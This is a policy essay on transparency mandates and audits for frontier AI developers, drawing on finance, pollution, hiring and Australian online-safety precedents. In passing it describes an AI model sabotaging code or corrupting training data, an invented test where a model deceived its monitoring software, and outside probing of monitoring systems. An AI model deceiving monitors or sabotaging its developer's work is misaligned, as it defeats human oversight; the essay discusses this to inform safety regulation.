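# Transparency Mandates for Frontier AI Developers: Standard Questions, Audits, and the Split Between Public and Confidential Answers

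## What a transparency mandate asks of an AI developer

A transparency mandate for frontier AI is a law that requires the companies building the most capable AI systems to answer questions about the dangers of those systems and about their own precautions. In its full form, every company gets the same questions, an outside auditor checks the answers, and the law specifies which answers are public and which only government may read. No regime in force combines all of these parts. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and send the state confidential summaries of certain risks (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*), but it does not require them to let an outsider check either. The European Union's code of practice asks for external evaluators, but the reports go privately to a regulator.

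The argument for mandatory disclosure starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than anyone else does. By the time a model reaches the public, its developer has tested it, watched it fail and often used it in-house, while outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to disclose and when. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety document at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* contrasts both releases with the companies' earlier promise to the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new models. The promise arguably set no deadline, but for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had run any safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

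The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on openness, and they averaged 47% for risks, 31% for how they reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites these scores and draws a parallel with older industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for public statements stressing doubt, and it took decades of lawsuits to bring the evidence out. ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming well while the company called such forecasts speculative.

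The comparison with tobacco and oil companies holds only in part, because those companies hid what they knew, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do. Bommasani and colleagues concede that disclosure can reveal only what the developer has found, which is one reason they want outsiders to test the models too.

### Who answers, what, and to whom

A covered developer is a company that a given law or proposal obliges to answer. Lawmakers generally want to cover only the makers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined these as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested a very large amount of computing power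 as an initial way to identify candidates. Laws have since used that proxy, commonly with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training. California reserves its stricter duties for developers that also take in more than $500 million a year. A computing threshold can miss a leading model, because better data or algorithms can produce one with less computing power.

A standard question set puts the same questions in the same words to every covered developer, so that readers can compare the answers and an auditor knows what to check. At present, developers disclose mainly through documents whose contents they largely decide themselves. One is the safety framework, in which a company sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy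 followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Another is the transparency report, often called a system card, which companies publish with a new model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some laws also require developers to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or serious harm that a model causes.

When developers choose what to disclose, they leave gaps. Outsiders' evidence on how far AI now automates AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases, and the early mandates do not focus on the matter, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET. The wording of the questions also matters. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, sees little value in chief executives' announcements of how much of their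 code AI writes. Cotra would instead ask what fraction of the changes to a company's code AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, which shows where humans have dropped out of the process.

A developer may support an answer with nothing more than a signed statement. Anthropic has proposed a transparency framework that would make a named officer responsible for the company's safety framework and require the company to confirm, before it deploys a frontier model, that it has put the safety framework into practice. Test results and internal records are stronger evidence. A regulator can also check some answers against each other. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, points out that the length of a training run, the computing power, the size of the dataset and the expected capability of the model should be consistent, because known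 regularities called scaling laws connect them. If a developer's four figures are inconsistent, the regulator has a reason to ask again.

That catches clumsy errors but not a consistent set of wrong figures, which someone can find only by looking inside the company. At present the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", as Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer. An audit is an outside party's check of whether a developer's answers are true and whether it does what it says. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information", and they grade audits by assurance level, meaning how much confidence the auditor's access and evidence can justify.

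Anyone can read the public tier, which contains answers or summaries of them, but only government or an auditor bound to secrecy sees the confidential tier. A single question can have an answer in each tier. In Belfield's scheme, a company would say publicly whether it considers its security good enough to meet its commitments, and would tell its home government which of five security levels it has reached and by what measures. Rival developers are another possible audience. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that a company could revise its own safety thresholds after learning of a danger that a competitor has found.

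The last part of a mandate is the penalty for a false or missing answer. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked AI companies to list their technical safety teams and the number of people on them, one company replied, "This matter is considered company confidential, and we prefer not to answer." Unlike a state, the institute had no power to compel an answer. But state fines can be modest. California fines a developer at most $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or breaking its own safety framework, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the stricter duties.

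### One question, three answers

A regulator might ask every covered developer which unreleased models it uses internally and what tests they underwent. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Such models write code, generate training data and help to build their successors. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a model could plant flaws in the company's software or corrupt the next model's training data if it pursued goals its makers did not intend or if an intruder had tampered with it. Until a model is released, outsiders cannot try it out themselves.

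A vague answer might be, "We use some pre-release models internally, after rigorous testing in line with our safety framework." Nearly any developer could say this, and hardly any evidence could prove it false. Real disclosures are sometimes almost as vague. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", which omits the tasks and the degree of supervision.

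In an invented example of a precise answer, the developer reports that it uses two unreleased models. The larger one writes and runs research code for up to six hours without human direction, and human experts review 40% of the changes it makes to the training process. Before staff got access, a team spent a week trying to make the model deceive the software that monitors it, and succeeded twice. These claims are specific enough that they could be shown to be false, and a reader can compare them with a competitor's answer, ask why the other 60% of changes go unreviewed, and check next quarter whether the answer has changed.

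The developer's answer may be false. There may be a third model, or the week of tests may have turned up five successes. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks, but they think the temptation is weak because regulators can later hold a published statement against the company. That seems optimistic for this question. Regulators can use the statement that way only if contrary evidence surfaces, and evidence about a model that is never released may surface only through a whistleblower or an accident.

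To check a developer's answers, an auditor compares its list of models with records of how it used its computing power. Any model that used a large share of that power but is missing from the list needs an explanation. The auditor also reads the test logs, including those for safeguards that failed, and interviews staff. The public might then see the developer's summary with the auditor's opinion attached, while the government receives the details.

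An outside check can also find problems that an honest developer would not disclose because it did not know about them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also ran broader risk assessments from February to March and from August to October 2026, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a cross-company assessment that year.

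The sample question is flawed because it asks only about models "that you have not released", so a developer could leave out a model that it sells to the public and also uses on its own training systems. Much of the literature also limits internal deployment to unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that carries out tasks that shape the company's AI research or infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can use it too. A standard question set has to settle such points in advance, or two developers in the same position can correctly give different answers.

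### Standards, licences and government tests

A pure duty of disclosure requires a developer to answer truthfully but does not regulate its conduct, so a developer that ran no tests can comply by saying so. Under a safety standard, the same answer would put the developer in breach. Anderljung and colleagues made this distinction in 2023, listing standards, reporting to regulators, and enforcement of the standards as separate building blocks of regulation. ARI (2026), an advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, similarly separates minimum safety standards, independent assurance that companies meet them, and confidential reports to government on the automation of AI research.

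When a law binds a company to its own published promises, as California's does, the company's safety framework becomes a standard it wrote for itself, and it has a reason to write that standard loosely. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that companies' existing policies are so weak and vague that checking compliance with them is not enough. It proposes a report that gathers the evidence for and against danger, including incidents and employees' views, whether or not the company has broken any rule.

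A licence goes further than a standard because the developer may not release the model until the government agrees, but it need not involve any transparency. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the US government was in effect licensing models in mid-2026: it had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and appeared to have limited an OpenAI model to a small set of companies, and nobody, not even officials, could say what a developer had to show to win approval.

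Government can also test a model itself, which gives officials first-hand evidence but may give the public none. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a compromise in which officials keep the tests classified but publish the criteria for choosing which models to examine. Testing and disclosure complement each other, because an evaluator who has a model for a few weeks learns what it can do but still has to ask the developer how its staff use it.

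### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

Bommasani and colleagues argue that public disclosure should frequently be the default because journalists, academics and civil society groups often spot technological harms that understaffed agencies miss. Cotra adds that nobody yet knows which indicators will matter for AI, so interpreting them takes open scientific debate. In Cotra's view, a small agency reading secret reports would struggle to understand the evidence in time or to raise an alarm that people believed. Cotra asks how governments could have carried out their measures against COVID-19 if they alone had seen the epidemiological data.

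Publishing the answers also lets outsiders compare developers and put pressure on them. Customers can choose a more careful supplier, investors and insurers can price the risk, and legislators can see where a rule is missing. Bommasani and colleagues expect verified public answers to produce a race to the top. Charnock and colleagues hope for the same, but warn that a developer may point to a competitor's weaker practices to excuse its own, and that news that one company has moved much of its computing power to internal research could make its rivals hurry.

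Publishing exactly how a model could assist with a weapon would be dangerous, and describing a company's defences in detail would help anyone who wants to steal the model. These risks do not justify secrecy about safety work in general. Charnock and colleagues separate the methods that shape a model's behaviour in training from the monitors and filters that catch violations. A company can mostly describe its training methods without exposing a weakness, but an adversary could use details of the monitors and filters to evade them.

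Trade secrets are harder to weigh, because the company claiming them usually knows best what they are worth. The dates of a training run can indicate a release date, and its computing power can indicate costs. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish information unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Belfield applies this test item by item. On training data, he notes the companies' claim of commercial sensitivity and also the allegation that openness would give evidence to copyright holders, which is not a trade-secret concern.

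The remaining reason for confidentiality is that it may make developers more candid. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that clearer protections would encourage developers to share information, including early briefings to government on a new capability or a worrying test result. Charnock and colleagues raise a related risk that a company will look less hard if it must publish whatever it finds. The argument has force, but confidentiality would withhold the answers that the public has most reason to want, and developers can easily pass off embarrassment as a security concern.

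One safeguard is to have outsiders review what companies withhold. Redwood Research's proposal would let a company redact the public version only under a published policy that covers key intellectual property and dangerous information. Outside reviewers would read the full and redacted versions and say publicly whether the redactions hide evidence of risk. Cotra raised the option of having each company report its figures to a third party that publishes only an industry-wide number. She doubted that this would conceal much, because there are so few frontier companies that people could guess whose figures were whose.

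## What audited disclosure achieved in finance, pollution and hiring

Several compulsory disclosure schemes in other fields have run long enough for researchers to measure their effects. AI proposals borrow most often from securities law, which requires companies to disclose information publicly to investors, and from bank supervision, in which examiners obtain information from banks confidentially.

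### Company reports and paid auditors

Since the 1930s, US law has made companies that sell shares to the public answer a fixed list of questions. Each year, a company files an annual report (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports (Form 10-Q). An outside auditor checks the financial statements in the annual report and reviews the quarterly ones less thoroughly. The questions are numbered the same way for every company, so an investor can compare two companies' answers.

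Companies use Form 8-K to report sudden events. They have four business days to file in most cases, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *How to Read an 8-K*. Bankruptcy always requires a filing, but for many other events the company first judges whether the event is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to think it important. The form also gives auditors some protection, because a company that changes auditors must report certain disagreements with the old one and any warning from it that it could no longer rely on what managers said. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that replaced its evaluator would have to disclose such disagreements and warnings.

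In 2023 the SEC added cyberattacks to the list of events that companies must report if they are material to investors. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, judge that companies now report attacks faster and in more comparable form, partly because of enforcement. But materiality to investors does not suit safety disclosures well. The 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that Strauss and colleagues collected from November 2022 to September 2025 were almost all about commercial deals and financial results. A worrying test result that costs the company no money may never count as material. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) therefore adds a second kind of materiality that covers effects on people and the environment.

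Investors seem to value these disclosures. In 1964 Congress extended the reporting duty from companies listed on exchanges to large companies whose shares traded elsewhere. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared the share prices of the two groups. Between the law's proposal and its entry into force, the companies it affected most gained 11.5% to 22.1% relative to the listed ones. Some of that gain may have come at insiders' expense. The gain also went to shareholders, so legislators can learn little from it about harms to everyone else.

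Even in finance, how often companies should report is disputed. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies replace the three quarterly reports with one semiannual report. Its chairman criticized the "rigidity" of the existing rules in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (Atkins, 2026). Four Wharton professors argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

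The system's weak point is that companies pay their own auditors. Enron, an energy trader, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in partnerships, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay for their audits under the act, but it barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made chief executives certify their companies' reports under threat of prison, and created a regulator to inspect the auditors.

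*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how much auditors' incentives matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The experiment moved a random half of 473 plants to a new arrangement, in which each plant got a randomly assigned auditor who drew a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. Auditors under the old arrangement tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Those under the new one were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot isolate the effect of who pays the auditor.

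### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate auditors. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct despite such a deficiency, and inspectors often cannot tell because they see the auditor's files but not the company's books.

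Across all firms, the deficiency rate rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, according to Thomson Reuters. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates 39% for 2024. The Big Four, which audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market, had a rate of 20% that year, while small firms outside the global networks had 61%. These figures overstate the deficiency rate of the average audit because inspectors mostly pick risky audits. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which inspectors chose 48 for risk and 12 at random.

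The results for 2025, which the board released in August 2026, were much better at all six of the largest firms. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives the counts:

| Firm | Deficient audits, 2024 inspections | Deficient audits, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| Ernst & Young | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
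| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the improvement. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a sceptical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that the earlier trend would have put the Big Four at 14% to 17%, not 8%. It puts the odds that chance alone explains the drop from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also contest draft findings before publication, and the law keeps those exchanges secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the audits improved or the PCAOB removed findings.

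Other evidence on whether the regulator has become more lenient is mixed. Cornerstone Research counted 28 enforcement actions over audits that the PCAOB completed in 2025 before its chair left in July, and only five afterwards. Yet PCAOB inspectors still found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined that year, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That does not look like general leniency, though the blog's suspicion is about the biggest firms. The calculation of odds rules out luck, but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose. The PCAOB could settle much of this by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why.

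The PCAOB's way of reporting criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls is worth copying. The board keeps these criticisms secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems to the board's satisfaction by then, which gives the firm a reason to cooperate and a deadline.

### Secret examinations of banks

Bank supervision relies mainly on confidential disclosure. Government examiners are assigned to the largest US banks all year, and they read internal records and question managers. Examiners grade each bank under the CAMELS system, which covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The grade is secret, even though it helps determine how much capital the bank must hold and what business it may do (Bloomberg Law, *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process*, 2026). A bank generally needs permission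 to disclose what its examiners concluded.

The official reason for keeping bank examinations secret is to encourage candour. *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, calls confidentiality necessary for the "candid information exchange" on which supervision rests. Publishing a bad grade might also start a run, in which depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure of a bank that examiners were trying to fix.

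Bank examinations were confidential, so investors in the financial crisis had to guess at banks' condition. In 2009 the Federal Reserve began to publish stress tests, which estimate how much capital each large bank would have left after the same hypothetical recession. The published results let outsiders compare banks, while examinations remain private because managers would be slower to admit some problems in public. The Fed long withheld details of its test models, partly so that banks could not tailor their holdings to the test. In November 2025, its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* proposed opening the models and scenarios to public comment. AI evaluators must likewise decide whether to publish their test questions.

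The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed the limits of the private tier. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's review, examiners issued 54 formal findings of problems at the bank from 2019 onward, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022, triple the average for similar banks.

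Supervisors took much longer to act on the warnings. In November 2021 they considered lowering the bank's rating, but Fed staff waived that year's rating so that the team could gather enough support for a downgrade, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. In May 2022 the supervisors issued three urgent findings on the bank's board, risk management and internal audit. They did not downgrade the bank until August, according to the Fed's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), and it collapsed seven months later.

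The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not made the bank fix the known problems quickly enough. According to testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), the examiners' directives also did not address the risks that made the bank fail. While the findings were secret, no legislator or depositor could ask why 31 of them were still open. After the failure, the Federal Reserve published many of the documents because it judged that the public interest now outweighed confidentiality.

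Public disclosure also worked badly, so publishing the confidential material might not have saved the bank. The bank's accounts for the end of 2022 showed paper losses of about $15 billion on one class of bonds, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. Few depositors reacted until March. The bank had not yet faced a Fed stress test, and the 2022 test would have missed the main danger because it assumed very low interest rates.

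In August 2026 the OCC proposed to loosen the secrecy slightly by letting banks share examination material in more circumstances and ending the material's heightened confidentiality after 25 years (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A 25-year limit would make secrecy effectively permanent for AI, where a model may be obsolete in a year or two.

### Pollution, tap water and restaurants

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known case for disclosure without a standard. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Larger factories must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. The law does not require factories to release less, but reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988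 and the late 1990s.

Some of that fall seems to be a response to publicity. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industries.

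The actual drop in pollution is less certain. Other environmental rules tightened in the same years, and factories supply their own figures, often as estimates. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the monitor readings. A factory also drops out of the inventory when its use of a chemical falls below the reporting threshold. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) calculated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Readers could make the same mistake with AI laws that use computing thresholds if they assume that a developer that files no report poses no risk.

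Restaurant grades were long the other standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. They also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and attributed a 20% fall in food-related illness to the grades.

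The illness result did not hold up when *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more years of hospital data and illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions would have fallen anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. This correction to one of the most cited findings in the field took 16 years to be published, which is a reason for caution about early claims that AI disclosure works.

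Evidence from tap water is more encouraging. Since the late 1990s, US water utilities have had to report contaminants to their customers every year, and the larger ones must mail the report to each household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts utilities and estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations by 30% to 44% at the larger ones. Households can rarely switch water supplier, so the pressure to improve presumably came through complaints and local politics, or from managers who did not want to send customers bad results.

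### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies audited disclosure to algorithms that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test each algorithm every year for race and gender bias, and the employer must post the results and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an algorithm selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it posts is very low.

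Hardly any employers posted an audit report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (under 5%) and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools, and employers have wide discretion to decide that a tool is out of scope because a human makes the real decision. The students could not distinguish employers that had no duty to post an audit from those that ignored it. An employer with a bad audit can therefore easily avoid posting it, and the audits that do appear probably make the tools in use look better than they are.

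In December 2025 the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA, a vendor's site.

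The audits are also narrow in scope. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for English competency. An impact ratio would not reveal that fault, because a useless tool can still treat every group alike.

### Conditions for success

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared transparency policies across finance, health, safety and the environment, and concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of people's routines. Users have to see the information when they are making a decision, and companies have to notice the changed decisions and respond. A restaurant grade posted in the window meets these conditions far better than an audit that is hard to find on an employer's careers page, which an applicant who needs the job can hardly act on anyway. The users need not be the general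 public. With the toxics inventory, much of the pressure on companies came from share traders.

The measure must also allow comparison, as accounting rules and chemical releases reported in pounds both do. But a total in pounds counts a mild irritant the same as a potent carcinogen, so a factory can improve its total by cutting the irritant instead of the carcinogen. A count of AI safety incidents would have the same defect unless the law also required some account of their severity.

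False answers need a penalty large enough for a company to notice. An executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison, and the toxics law began with fines of up to $25,000 per violation per day. New York City's law on hiring tools has a maximum fine of $1,500 per violation. But the size of the penalty matters less if nobody can detect the lie. The EPA could punish a factory that failed to report much more easily than one that reported a conveniently low estimate, because checking the estimate meant measuring the pollution.

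## Large online platforms made to answer safety questions, 2021 to 2026

Australia, the European Union and California have required large technology companies to answer questions about the safety of their services. Australia's regulator writes the questions and publishes a summary of the answers. The EU makes platforms assess their own risks and hire an auditor to check that they comply with the law. California asked how platforms police certain kinds of speech, and a federal appeals court ruled against its central questions.

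### An Australian notice from question to summary

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the Australian government sets Basic Online Safety Expectations for social media, messaging and similar services. These include taking reasonable steps to keep users safe and to limit access to harmful material. A company can fall short of the Expectations without breaking the law, but it is legally required to answer as fully as it can if the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, sends it a notice asking what it does to meet them.

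In February 2023 the Commissioner's office, known as eSafety, sent notices about child sexual abuse to Google, Twitter, TikTok, Twitch and Discord. Twitter's notice had 31 questions, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026). Most called for a yes, a no or a number, followed by an explanation. Twitter had 35 days to fill in eSafety's template.

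eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations*, a summary published in October 2023, describes an exchange with Twitter about whether the company had any measures to detect livestreamed abuse. Twitter first replied that it no longer had live video because it had shut down its Periscope app. When eSafety pointed out that Twitter's own account was promoting live broadcasts, Twitter said that some vetted media partners could still broadcast, but did not say what tools it had used when the feature was open to everyone. After eSafety published the summary, Twitter told it that the response on livestreaming had been inaccurate because of "an inadvertent error" and sent a new one.

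eSafety caught the error because anyone could watch broadcasts on Twitter. It does not verify the answers it publishes, although companies have a duty to answer truthfully.

Before publishing, eSafety showed each company a draft of its summary and considered the company's objections. It withheld some commercial secrets, and it consulted police and child safety experts about which details could help offenders. For example, it kept secret the signals that platforms use to recognise banned users who return under a new name, but graded the number of signals as "minimal", "several" or "multiple". The grades showed that Google's services checked few signals and Twitter checked many. An AI regulator could similarly publish roughly how many independent checks a developer's monitoring systems apply to a model's actions, while keeping the checks themselves confidential.

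### What the answers revealed

The answers showed that Google did not use its own tool for recognising known abuse videos on Gmail, Messages or Chat, although it offers the tool to other companies. The share of abuse material that Twitter found without a user report fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after the company changed ownership. The median time to act on a user's report ranged from 5.2 minutes for public posts on TikTok to 13 hours for direct messages on Discord.

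eSafety could make these comparisons only where companies had answered the same question. It tailored each notice to the company's services and to gaps in what the company had already published, then built tables from the questions that overlapped. Twitter is missing from the comparison of median times because it would say only that it responded to 90% of reports within 24 hours, a figure that can't be compared directly with a median.

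A single notice also shows a company's practices at only one point in time. In 2024 eSafety began sending notices that required Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to answer every six months for two years, according to eSafety's *A baseline for online safety transparency*. With the second report in that series, eSafety (2026) credited the companies with some improvements but said that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were still failing to close critical gaps. A July 2026 report found that many platforms had declined to use available technology, such as software that recognises the scripts of sexual extortionists, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). The repeated answers showed which companies had changed, but eSafety could not force a company to change because the Expectations are not binding.

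### The penalty against X

Twitter left some boxes blank, including the number of engineers working on safety. Google gave generic answers to some questions or combined answers for several services, and received a formal warning. eSafety judged Twitter's failures more serious and in October 2023 gave it an infringement notice for A$610,500.

By then Twitter, Inc. no longer existed. It had merged into X Corp. two weeks before its answers were due, and X argued in court that it did not have to comply with a notice addressed to the old company. The Federal Court rejected the argument in October 2024. X appealed and lost on every ground in July 2025, according to eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*.

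X then admitted that it had left five questions or parts of questions unanswered, and had answered others incompletely, although it was able to answer them. In May 2026 the court ordered it to pay A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs and a penalty of A$650,000, which both sides had agreed on. The maximum was A$687,500. The judge wrote that a penalty near the maximum would be a real deterrent and "not simply a cost of doing business". That is hard to believe of a company that Elon Musk had bought for US$44 billion. eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* puts more weight on the precedent, which took three years to set, that companies offering services to Australians must comply with Australian regulation.

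The court also kept X's full answers confidential because they describe how it detects abuse material and could help offenders evade detection. Officials and judges can read them, while the public has eSafety's summary.

The litigation over eSafety's notices also limited what the regulator may ask. According to eSafety's list of its legal proceedings, a tribunal confirmed that the Commissioner can put questions to companies but held that the questions must be framed around the Expectations. If a legislature wants a regulator to ask AI developers about a subject such as the automation of their research, it would be safer to name that subject in the law, because a developer may otherwise be able to refuse the question.

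### Notices to AI companion companies

In October 2025 eSafety sent notices to four companies whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked them about age checks, safety staff, training data, tests and filters on what users type and what the models produce. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* is one of the few published examples of a regulator compelling AI companies to describe their safeguards in detail.

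None of the four companies had robust age checks. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, while Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to it (Nomi had seven staff in all). All four said they did red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. eSafety learned that Chub AI and Nomi had tested only some of their models only because it also asked how many models each company used and which ones it had tested.

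The companies had no common measure for answering another question, in which eSafety asked for the error rate and confidence score of each safety tool. Chub AI had neither figure. Nomi no longer recorded them for some tools and did not know them for others. Chai rated its error rates high, medium or low, and Character.AI said that its methods did not translate into such numbers. The answers are useful because they show that some companies did not know how well their filters worked, but they cannot be used to rank the filters.

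Some of the companies changed their services after receiving the notices. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for Australian users under 18 and introduced age checks, Chai stopped offering free access in Australia, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. The notices were probably only part of the reason, because new Australian codes on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026. The codes bind such companies and carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach, which gave the companies a stronger reason to act than a published summary did.

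eSafety ran no technical tests of the companies' claims. By November 2026 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was asking for stronger powers and skills to examine platforms and AI systems independently, because company assurances could not establish whether safeguards worked, as Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports. Parliament was then considering a bill that would add a duty of care and risk assessments to the scheme, the subject of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

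### Europe's yearly audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires risk assessments and outside checks. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of its population. Peers (2026) summarises their duties in *Digital Services Act*. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. They must then reduce those risks under Article 35 and hire an independent auditor every year under Article 37. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

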